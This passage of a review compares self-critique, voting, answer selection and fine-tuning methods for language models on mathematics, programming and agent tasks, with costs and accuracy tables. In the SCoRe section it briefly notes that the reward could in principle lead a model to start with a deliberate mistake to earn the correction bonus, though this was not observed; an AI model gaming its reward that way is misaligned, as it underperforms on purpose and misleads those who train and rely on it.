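A sampled chain took 536 tokens on average, so Self-Refine used about as many tokens as five chains. Voting was 6.3 points more accurate than Self-Refine, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 11.1 points.

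Self-Refine was no more accurate than a single chain of thought, which used about a fifth as many tokens. The two had identical accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and test, and Self-Refine got four fewer questions right in the sixth. Voting was more accurate than Self-Refine mainly because the extra samples raised accuracy, while the extra critiques didn't.

None of the 36 comparisons across all methods showed a method that was reliably better than voting, and ten showed one that was reliably worse. In all ten, the model had inspected its own output, either to revise it or to pick the best of several answers. These counts are corrected for the number of methods tested within each combination. Only two of the ten losses remain significant when the correction covers all 36 comparisons.

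The direction of the results is more convincing than most of the individual differences. All 18 comparisons involving self-inspection were negative. But they aren't independent, because many share the same questions and baseline samples. Mirzaei also chose this grouping only after seeing the results. With 150 questions, the experiment could typically detect differences of five or six points, so it could have missed a small benefit.

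Reflexion can do well in these comparisons even when its reflection loop never runs. On the 1.5B model, where the loop never triggered, it scored 74.0 percent on GSM8K. This was 3.9 points above the baseline matched for token use, because Reflexion had used only 323 tokens. The difference means little, since a single chain of thought, which is practically the same procedure, scored 72.0 percent. On the 3B model, Reflexion stopped after the first answer on 77 percent of GSM8K questions but on only 31 percent of MATH-500 questions.

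Mirzaei also tested a version that always reflected and retried three times. It was less accurate than voting in every combination, by 4.2 to 10.1 points. This version tests whether reflection helps when it happens, though it isn't the published Reflexion method. Anyone who evaluates a loop that triggers its own actions should report how often it does so.

The size of the losses depends partly on the 1,024-token limit on each call, which cut off some long solutions to MATH-500 problems before they reached an answer. A vote can still succeed if one sample is cut off, but a method that returns a single text fails if that text is cut off. On the 109 questions where every method produced a readable answer with the 7B model, Self-Refine's deficit fell from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Those questions are easier than average, so 4.5 points isn't necessarily the better estimate.

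The experiment has other limits. A single author, Mirzaei, used one set of prompts and ran each method once. The models are small, date from 2024 and aren't reasoning models, and both tests are in mathematics. Mirzaei did release the code and all the model outputs, so others can check the grading.

### Picking an answer and counting votes

The most informative of Mirzaei's tests keeps the candidate answers fixed. The model answers a question eight times, then is given all eight solutions and picks the one it rates most likely to be right. A program can instead pick the most common answer among the same eight. Any difference between the two results must come from how the answer is chosen.

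| Model and test | Model picks | Program counts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting was significantly better for the two smaller models, but at 7B the differences could be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the 7B model picked the majority answer on all but 32 of 300 questions. The published percentages imply that exactly one of the two answers was right in 11 of those 32 cases, and that the model picked it in only three. To beat counting, a model has to pick the right answer in more than half of the cases where exactly one is right.

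The models may have picked badly because the prompt told them to reply with only the number of the best solution. The smallest model chose the first solution about three quarters of the time, whatever it contained. A model that works through the solutions before choosing could do better.

SELF-POT, an October 2026 benchmark by Yang, Li and colleagues, provides such a test. It gave five lower-priced reasoning models 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, app workflows and command-line work, and counted the dollar cost of every model call. In mathematics, each model wrote three solutions, then read them, checked the decisive steps and selected one. If the model made no usable choice, the first available answer was submitted. This method produced 186 right answers out of 292, compared with 182 for a vote among the same solutions.

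The model's pick was right on ten of the 16 questions where only one of the two methods was right. That is better than three out of 11, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 45 percent of the time. With these models, picking no longer seems worse than counting, but it is still more expensive. Leaving out the selection call would have saved 12 to 21 percent of the cost.

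A model can also use several candidate answers to write a new one. *Learning to Refine* (2025) tested this on competition mathematics with models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the new answer was consistently better than a single attempt. According to the paper, voting among the same candidates also improves accuracy substantially, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from writing a new answer.

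### What happens when a critique or selection fails

The programming results in SELF-POT depended heavily on what the system did when the model failed to choose. Each of the five models attempted 100 programming problems, giving 500 attempts per method. The problems come with public examples of inputs and correct outputs, and separate hidden tests determine the score.

| Method | Right submissions out of 500 |
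|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three programs, model picks one | 376 |
| The same, but keep the first available program if the model's choice fails | 437 |
| Three programs, submit the one that passes the most public examples | 453 |

In the original procedure, the model often wrote a correct program but then ran out of tokens while judging the candidates or gave no readable choice, so the system submitted nothing. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55 of them. In 27 of the 33 lost cases it made no usable choice, and in the other six it chose a wrong program.

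Keeping the first available program as a fallback recovered 61 correct submissions without extra compute. This turned an 8.6-point loss relative to a single attempt into a 3.6-point gain. Without the fallback, extra samples would have appeared to make programming performance worse, when the real problem was that the system discarded finished programs.

Choosing by the public examples was cheaper and more accurate. It saved 12 to 49 percent of the model costs, depending on the model, because it needed no selection call. In the 457 cases with at least one correct program, this rule submitted a correct one 453 times. Running the examples is a form of external feedback, so the result fits the earlier evidence on self-critique. Yang, Li and colleagues applied the alternative rules afterwards to programs they had already collected, which allows a clean comparison between the rules but isn't a new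 trial at equal spending.

Judging also uses many more tokens than it did in 2024. GPT-4 gave one-word verdicts, but a reasoning model may think at length before giving its verdict. While developing SELF-POT, Yang, Li and colleagues recorded a critique that used 58,173 tokens to produce 255 characters of visible text. When they limited critiques to an eighth or a sixteenth of the token allowance for an answer, the model stopped in the middle of its reasoning and gave no verdict. A developer who limits the length of critiques therefore needs a rule for what to submit when a critique doesn't finish.

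Only two of the five models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next, had enough room in their context windows for the full critique-and-revision procedure, which ran once per task.

| Model and domain | First answer right | Final answer right | Cost of one attempt | Cost with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, mathematics (60) | 46 | 48 | $0.051 | $0.096 |
| Qwen3-Next, mathematics (60) | 31 | 30 | $0.048 | $0.059 |
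| DeepSeek Flash, programming (100) | 99 | 98 | $0.013 | $0.017 |
| Qwen3-Next, programming (100) | 76 | 76 | $0.019 | $0.025 |

Across 320 tasks, revision gained two right answers and lost two. One gain came after the first attempt ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and one loss occurred when the critique used up its tokens and the system submitted nothing. The other two changes were a real correction and a real mistake. The older models in earlier experiments often changed right answers to wrong ones, but these reasoning models hardly changed anything, perhaps because they had already checked their work in the first answer.

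DeepSeek Flash got 48 mathematics problems right after revising its answers, while two independent attempts at a similar price got 47. Two attempts are a weak baseline because a tie goes to the first answer. Voting among three attempts got 50 right for $0.144. The token budgets in SELF-POT are upper limits, so these methods didn't cost the same, and a developer should compare the actual costs rather than the limits.

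### Reviews in the middle of an agent's work

Agents can't use repeated sampling in the same way, because an attempt may change the environment. In the workflow tasks, an agent operates simulated apps and can't reset them under the SELF-POT rules. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore had the agent draft several plans, pick one and carry out only that plan. In a separate method, the model reviewed its progress every two turns and added advice to its own context. The review prompt included instructions to preserve successful actions and to check the visible state before claiming success.

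DeepSeek Flash completed 78 of 160 workflows without added plans or regular reviews. It completed 82 with two plans and 81 with four, but only 55 with regular reviews. With reviews, it completed 11 workflows that it had failed without them, but failed 34 that it had completed. This loss remains statistically significant after correction for all 44 comparisons in the benchmark. The reviews also raised the cost per workflow from 2 to 3 cents.

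The result is strong evidence against this form of review, but it doesn't show how the reviews did harm. The researchers ran the agent separately under each method, so they didn't observe a review spoil a run that was going well. The benchmark's terms of use also kept them from reading the individual runs. They tested the method on only one other model, Qwen3-Next, which completed no workflows with or without reviews.

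Formatting failures make some of the other agent results hard to interpret. When the models had to choose between two plans, 117 of GPT-OSS-120B's 160 runs and 159 of MiniMax M2.5's failed at the planning or selection stage. Their low scores mostly reflect failure to follow the required format, so they are weak evidence about the value of comparing plans. On the command-line tasks, DeepSeek Flash solved three of 30 with a single plain run, three with either number of plans and none with reviews, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

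### One answer from a stronger model

A developer with more money to spend can also switch to a better model. Yang, Li and colleagues compared the five cheaper models with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the most accurate DeepSeek Flash method in each domain, which was also the best result from any of the five models.

| Domain | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | Cost per task | DeepSeek Flash, best method | Cost per task |
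|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 of 60 | $0.103 | 52 of 60, picking from three answers | $0.176 |
| Programming | 93 of 100 | $0.028 | 99 of 100, one attempt | $0.013 |
| Workflows | 148 of 160 | $0.097 | 82 of 160, picking from two plans | $0.020 |
| Command line | 13 of 30 | $1.930 | 3 of 30, one attempt | $0.307 |

In mathematics, DeepSeek Flash cost more than Opus 5.5 and got fewer answers right. Its output tokens cost $1.20 per million, compared with $20 for Opus, but it uses far more of them. At these prices, 10.3 cents buys at most about 5,200 output tokens from Opus, while the 5.1 cents spent on a single Flash attempt buys about 42,500.

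The ranking also depends on when one buys, because these are DeepSeek's peak rates and its off-peak rates are about half as high. At half price, picking from three answers costs 8.8 cents and voting among them costs 7.2 cents, both less than Opus. But they get only 52 and 50 problems right, compared with 57 for Opus, so the choice depends on how much an additional right answer is worth.

The pattern is reversed for programming, but not because of extra computation. DeepSeek Flash solved 99 problems on its first attempt, for less than half the price of Opus. Opus solved 93, but six of its seven failed solutions used numpy, a common software library that was missing from the test environment. With numpy installed, Opus also solved 99.

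On workflows, Flash cost a fifth as much as Opus but completed just over half as many tasks. None of the methods tested brought Flash close to Opus's completion rate. A developer who needs most workflows to succeed should therefore consider a better model before adding plans or reviews to a cheaper one.

### Latency and input tokens

Methods that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time, because a model can generate independent samples in parallel but has to finish an answer before revising it. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) therefore counts both total tokens and "sequential tokens", which a model must generate one after another. With voting over eight answers, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, generated about 106,000 tokens in total but only 18,300 in sequence. A critique loop with the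 same total would take almost six times as long at the same speed per token.

Agarwal and colleagues generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions. No strategy was best for every model and dataset. When plenty of computation is available, they recommend a majority vote over many samples for every type of model they tested. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, didn't improve as they increased the number of partial answers, and often got worse. They didn't test critique loops, so their results support voting as a strong baseline but don't show how self-critique would compare.

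When less computation is available, the study recommends a single plain answer for some models. For others, it recommends starting many answers at once and keeping the first to finish, because these models' shorter answers tend to be more accurate. The reported token count for this second method looks too low. If QwQ-32B runs eight attempts until the first finishes at about 9,600 tokens, it should generate about 77,000 tokens in total, but the study reports 10,400. That figure appears to leave out most of the tokens in the unfinished attempts, which a deployer would still have to pay for.

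Counting only generated tokens understates the cost of self-critique, because the model also rereads its earlier drafts. In a hypothetical example, a question takes 200 tokens, an answer 500 and a critique 100. Three rounds of Self-Refine generate 2,300 tokens and read 8,300. Five independent samples generate slightly more, 2,500, but read at most 1,000. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, Self-Refine costs 7.9 cents and the five samples cost 5.4 cents. Seven samples could be bought for the price of Self-Refine. Discounts for text that the provider has already processed would reduce the difference.

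Picking the best of several answers has the same problem, since the model has to read all the candidates. When Mirzaei recalculated the results with input tokens included, this method trailed voting at equal cost by 16.8 points instead of 14.1 for the 3B model on MATH-500.

### Why gains over a single answer can still be real

In Mirzaei's experiment, a debate among three copies of the 3B model raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7 percent for one sampled answer to 64.0 percent. Voting with the same number of tokens reached 66.4 percent. Comparing the debate only with one sampled answer would have shown the 8.3-point gain, but not whether the debate was a good use of the tokens.

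Voting also isn't an option for open-ended tasks such as writing summaries. Mirzaei notes that Self-Refine was largely meant for such tasks, where a critique can improve many small things and the realistic alternative may be to pick one draft arbitrarily. Results from mathematics therefore don't rule out a benefit from self-critique on these tasks.

Some evidence favours refinement even where voting is possible. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat parallel self-consistency at equal computation for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, without additional training. The paper's title credits "inverse-entropy voting", which weights answers by the model's certainty, so this isn't a test of a plain critique loop. The paper also covers newer models than Mirzaei could test. Both results may be right, but a direct test of Self-Refine against voting on current models would be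 more informative than either.

Revision may also beat sampling when answers are easy to check. In the experiment by Stav and colleagues, Mistral Large's accuracy on satisfiability problems rose from 34.6 to 65.0 percent after one revision, which took two calls in total. Two independent attempts with the same initial accuracy would include a right answer at most 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.654²), so they could not have matched revision even with a perfect way to choose between them. This comparison counts calls, so it would be less favourable to revision if the revised answers were much longer than the first ones.

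## Experiments that change the model's weights

Prompted self-critique often fails because the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Fine-tuning could teach it to do this, but it could also improve the model's first answers, leaving less for a critique to fix, or damage unrelated abilities. Judging a fine-tuning experiment therefore requires knowing how training changed the model's first answers, its revisions and its performance on other tasks.

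### Why imitating corrections isn't enough

The simplest way to teach self-correction is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of this in 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They had the model attempt problems twice. One method, STaR, trains on the cases where a wrong first answer became right. The other, Pair-SFT, pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, even if the model never made that correction. They then repeated the two methods with extra examples in which both answers were right, so that the model would learn not to change right answers.

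| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right answers added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

STaR made the damage worse. All its training examples began with a wrong answer, so none showed when to leave an answer unchanged. Adding examples that began with right answers largely fixed this, but with the same addition to Pair-SFT, revision neither repaired nor spoiled any answers. Pair-SFT without these examples did best, repairing 27 of 500 answers and spoiling 18. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time.

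Much of the trouble arises because the model learns to fix mistakes that differ from the ones it makes after training. During training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new answers. The same happened with code when Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. Pair-SFT raised the success rate at repairing faulty programs from another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

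### How SCoRe rewards revision

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes. However, when Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to both attempts, both improved but the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing its answers, which is the easier way to earn full reward on the training problems.

Their solution, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages:

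1. The model earns reward only for its second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't earn more by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
2. The model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α(R₂ − R₁). R₁ and R₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1.

With α = 2, and leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model, the rewards in the second stage add up as follows:

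| First answer | Second answer | R₁ + R₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A model now receives a lower total reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for getting both answers wrong. The total is also higher for correcting a wrong answer than for giving two right ones, so in principle a model could gain by starting with a deliberate mistake. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where the accuracy of first answers rose. The next table compares SCoRe with the earlier methods and with Self-Refine, the prompted loop of critique and revision. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the published shares.

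| Method | First answer | After revision | Repair rate r | Damage rate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| STaR with right answers added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After SCoRe training, the share of problems on which revision spoiled a right answer fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, or from 79 problems to seven. Revision by the trained model also repaired 29 wrong answers, so it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. A split of 29 to seven would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Most of the improvement comes from spoiling fewer right answers, since the untrained model already repaired 23 wrong ones. By the break-even threshold r/(r + d), revision would help the untrained model only if its initial accuracy were below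 24 percent, whereas it helps the trained model up to 86 percent.

Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which is the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points and the untrained model's loss of 11.2. The untrained model's first answer is a better baseline, because nobody would deploy a self-correction loop that lowers accuracy by 11 points. SCoRe's final accuracy is 11.8 points above that baseline, and 7.4 of those points come from better first answers.

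A more demanding baseline is a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once. It reached 61.8 percent on its first attempt and fell to 59.4 percent when it revised. SCoRe reached 64.4 percent after its extra call, 2.6 points, or 13 problems, above that model's first attempt. Leaving out the first stage of SCoRe lowered its final accuracy to 61.4 percent, and leaving out the bonus lowered it to 62.6 percent. These differences are small for a test of 500 problems.

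Combining trained revision with voting can also beat voting alone when both produce the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent answers gained 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 answers, each revised once, gained 10.5. Matching the number of solutions rather than tokens leaves out the compute used to reread the first answers. On code, revision after SCoRe training raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 52.4 to 64.6 percent. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

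### Teaching a reasoning model to critique finished answers

Gemini 1.5 Flash was not a reasoning model. Reasoning models often recheck their steps while they work, but this evidently doesn't carry over to judging a finished solution. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. When asked to critique its own finished solutions, the model with 7 billion parameters never wrote an informative critique, and the one with 32 billion did so in 8.5 percent of cases.

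They then fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples, which they built with two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B:

1. A large model solves a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. A large model is told whether the answer is right and writes a critique with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
3. If the answer was wrong, a large model revises it. The example is kept only if the revision is right.
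4. The smaller model learns from these examples, mixed with ordinary solutions that contain no critique.

After training, the model critiques a summary of its own solution and revises the solution until it marks the answer correct, with a limit of three revisions for the 7B model and one for the 32B model. Xu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model, the original model prompted to think again, and a model fine-tuned on the same questions without critiques. The table gives the average over their four mathematics tests.

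| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 58.7% | 67.8% |
| Prompted to think again | 60.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuned without critiques | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuned with critiques, then revises | 66.3% | 77.6% |

Training on critiques scored four to five points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's averages show a larger advantage of eight points for the 7B model because they include GPQA, the multiple-choice science test. The original 7B model scored 20.7 percent on GPQA, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, so many of its responses were probably cut off or in the wrong format. Some of its rise to 44.4 percent may reflect more usable answers. The paper's text also reports an 18.2-point gain for the 32B model on AIME 2025, the mathematics competition, but its results show a gain of 14.2 points, from 54.4 to 68.6 percent.

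The training mainly improved the 7B model's revisions and the 32B model's first answers. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's first-answer accuracy rose only from 56.7 to 57.3 percent, but revision then raised accuracy to about 66 percent. The 32B model's first-answer accuracy rose from 72.1 to 77.7 percent, and revision added only two more points.

Revising took fewer tokens than generating a second answer would have. On AIME 2024, the 7B model generated 13,500 tokens for its first answer and 24,900 with all three rounds. Voting can only help with at least three answers, and three would have taken about 60 percent more tokens than the first answer and its revisions together. Xu and colleagues report no results for voting with the trained model, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

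It's not clear why imitation worked here after failing for Kumar and colleagues. Double-Checker's examples used mistakes from other, larger models, while Kumar and colleagues used the model's own, so one would expect imitation to work less well here. But Double-Checker's examples contained explicit critiques, written with knowledge of the right answer, and its loop stops revising an answer once the model approves it. Either could explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and amounts of reasoning.

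Xu and colleagues tested a reasoning model, prompted critique and fine-tuning on the same questions, which makes the study useful for comparing the three approaches. However, it didn't compare them at equal total cost. To do that, researchers would have to include the training run and the large models' output in the cost of the fine-tuned models, then spend the same amount on extra samples from the original model. The result would also depend on how many questions the training cost was spread over.

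### Training a separate critic

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model, a critic, to check its answers. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models in *Critique-RL*. The critic judges an answer and writes feedback, and the answering model then revises the answer.

Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was right. This made it too cautious: it protected right answers but left many errors in place. A reward that favoured repaired errors made it too aggressive, and its critiques more often changed right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, it also earns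 a reward when the revised answer is right, and the reward for correct verdicts continues at a lower weight.

The table shows the results for the 7B model. The last column shows the score a critic would get by always giving the same verdict, "right" or "wrong", whichever is more often correct. AQuA is a multiple-choice algebra test.

| Test | Accuracy without critic | With critic trained on examples | With critic trained by Critique-RL | Correct verdicts, trained on examples | Correct verdicts, Critique-RL | Constant verdict |
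|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 85.2% | 54.3% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 90.4% | 75.7% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 63.4% |

On GSM8K, the critic trained on examples judged answers only slightly better than a critic that calls everything right. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the verdicts on all three tests, which is strong evidence that models can learn to recognise errors. The effect on final accuracy was more uneven. On AQuA, the gain was 2.4 points, or six questions. The critic also helped on tests it hadn't trained on, adding 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 2.0 on the much harder TheoremQA.

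Xi and colleagues report that answering, critiquing and revising used computation more efficiently than sampling three times as many answers and voting. But the answering model received only supervised training, while the critic also received 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same reinforcement learning might have improved the answering model's first answers. The experiment didn't test this, so it shows that a trained critic works, but not that training one is the best use of the training budget.

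### When training for one answer weakens repeated sampling

Fine-tuning usually aims to make a single answer as good as possible. A system that samples many answers benefits from different training. If it can reliably pick a correct answer from 100 samples, for example, it already solves questions that the model gets right half the time, so further training on them is wasted.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, changed the training objective to reflect this. With N samples, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. They train on this quantity instead of p, which amounts to multiplying the usual training signal for each example by

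w = Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

For N = 64, a question that the model answers correctly 1 percent of the time keeps about 72 percent of its usual weight. If the model answers correctly 10 percent of the time, the question keeps less than 1 percent of its usual weight, because 64 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model would otherwise miss altogether.

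In a test on MATH with Mistral-7B, a small open model, training for 64 samples lowered single-answer accuracy from 15.8 to 13.5 percent but raised coverage with 64 samples from 59.8 to 67.6 percent. A developer benefits from the higher coverage only with a good way to find the right answer, such as running tests on code. In a separate experiment on majority voting, the best version raised accuracy with 64 votes from 23.9 to 26.2 percent. This gain is much less certain because the standard errors are about two points.

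A fine-tuned model that beats the original when each answers once may do worse when each answers 64 times. Developers who plan to use voting or tests should therefore compare the two models with the same number of samples they will use in deployment.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

Reinforcement learning reduces a whole attempt to a single score. If an agent runs the wrong search and then answers incorrectly, the score is 0, and it takes many attempts to work out which step caused the failure. A written critique could identify the bad search immediately. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses such critiques during development to improve the prompt, so the deployed system doesn't need a critique loop.

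GEPA starts from a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs the system on a few training tasks.
2. A language model reads the records of these runs, including error messages and other feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores better on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

When GEPA chooses a prompt to continue from, it favours those with the best score on at least one validation task, even if their average isn't the highest. This keeps good ideas that haven't yet raised the average score. On four tasks, this approach gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always continued from the prompt with the best average.

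Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on the open model Qwen3 8B. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. A rollout is one run of the system plus its scoring. The tasks included HoVer, which involves checking claims against documents, PUPA, which involves using an outside model without revealing private information, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

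| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average lead was about six points, and it came almost entirely from the first three tasks, which require several steps and had starting prompts that explained very little. For the second search on HotpotQA, the starting prompt only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of what it had found. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini told it to search for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. Such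 advice is hard to discover from a final score, even though it is easy to write down.

AIME was the exception, with GRPO ahead by six points. This may be because a competition problem already states everything the model needs, so a better prompt can't add much and the model has to get better at mathematics. But the test has only 30 problems, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

The reinforcement learning baseline may also have been weak. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their own GRPO runs used LoRA, but training all the weights gave similar results. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting prompts works better with a small budget of rollouts, but it provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve with a large one.

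Prompts also have the practical advantage that they can be reused on a different model. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0. A developer who fine-tunes Qwen can't transfer the new weights to another model and would have to train again.

### A test of GEPA on newer models

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA in October 2026 on two reasoning models run on their own computers. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompts. They used 250 problems from MATH-500 and 500 questions from HotpotQA, and also tried a handwritten prompt. They didn't test reinforcement learning.

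| Test and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2% | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2% | 82.2% | 79.7% |

Both gains on MATH-500 were statistically significant. On HotpotQA, GEPA kept the original prompt for Qwen because it found nothing better, and its new prompt for DeepSeek made no significant difference. The HotpotQA scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

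The original result was the reverse, with the largest gain on HotpotQA, but the two experiments used different versions of the benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues had the model search for documents, whereas Giummarra and colleagues gave it ten paragraphs that included the relevant ones, so GEPA had no search query to improve. The reasoning models also already did well with one line of instruction.

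Some of the improvement in mathematics comes from formatting. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek required exact values instead of decimals and only the boxed final answer. The share of answers in a readable format rose from 90.4 to 94.0 percent. That helps if other software has to read the answers, but it doesn't mean that the model solves more problems.

With the longer prompt, Qwen's average input grew from about 163 to 1,414 tokens, and total tokens per response rose by 63 percent. But its outputs were shorter, and it responded about 31 percent faster. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do for Claude Opus 5.5, the longer prompt would be roughly 10 percent cheaper.

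Giummarra and colleagues also give a warning that applies to fine-tuning as much as to prompts. Another method they tested, SkillOpt, edits a document of advice for the model. On HotpotQA, it raised Qwen's validation score by 15.6 points, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2. Anyone who tries many versions on the same questions and keeps the best will see an apparent gain even if no version is really better. They estimate its size as

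(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where k is the number of versions, n is the number of validation questions and σ is the standard deviation of the change in score per question. With 20 versions, 100 questions and the σ of 0.32 from one of their runs, the apparent gain is about eight points. The formula treats the versions as independent, which they aren't, so it is only a rough guide. A developer who picks the best of many training checkpoints faces the same problem and needs fresh questions for the final test.

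### Small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones

For a narrow task, a developer can fine-tune a very small model instead of prompting a large one. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) compared the two approaches on Maltese tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, translating and writing headlines. They prompted 55 open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and fine-tuned three models with 126 to 300 million parameters separately for each task. The training sets ranged from 595 to a million examples.

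Without examples in the prompt, the large models did worse than the small fine-tuned ones on every task except sentiment analysis, where some of them beat one of the three small models. Adding one example to the prompt narrowed the gap but left it large on most tasks. Aya-101 was the best prompted model overall. BERTu is a Maltese model that can only classify text, while mT5-Small can also generate it. Micallef and Borg also estimated how many arithmetic operations each approach needs.

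| Model | Parameters | Operations to train for one task | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu, fine-tuned | 126 million | 1.54 × 10¹⁶ | 3.28 × 10¹⁰ |
| mT5-Small, fine-tuned | 300 million | 7.19 × 10¹⁵ | 7.14 × 10⁹ |
| Aya-101, prompted | 13 billion | 0 | 5.84 × 10¹² |

BERTu makes up for the cost of its training computation after about 2,650 queries, and mT5-Small after about 1,230, according to the break-even formula. The formula leaves out the cost of collecting and labelling the training data, which is probably much higher than that of the computation.

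Testing on Maltese gives fine-tuning an advantage, because many of the large models had been trained on little or no Maltese. Those that had been trained on it did better, and exposure to the language mattered more than model size. A limited comparison of GPT-4o with the fine-tuned models gave mixed results. The experiment therefore supports fine-tuning where general models are weak, but it can't show whether this advantage holds for English or for the strongest current models.

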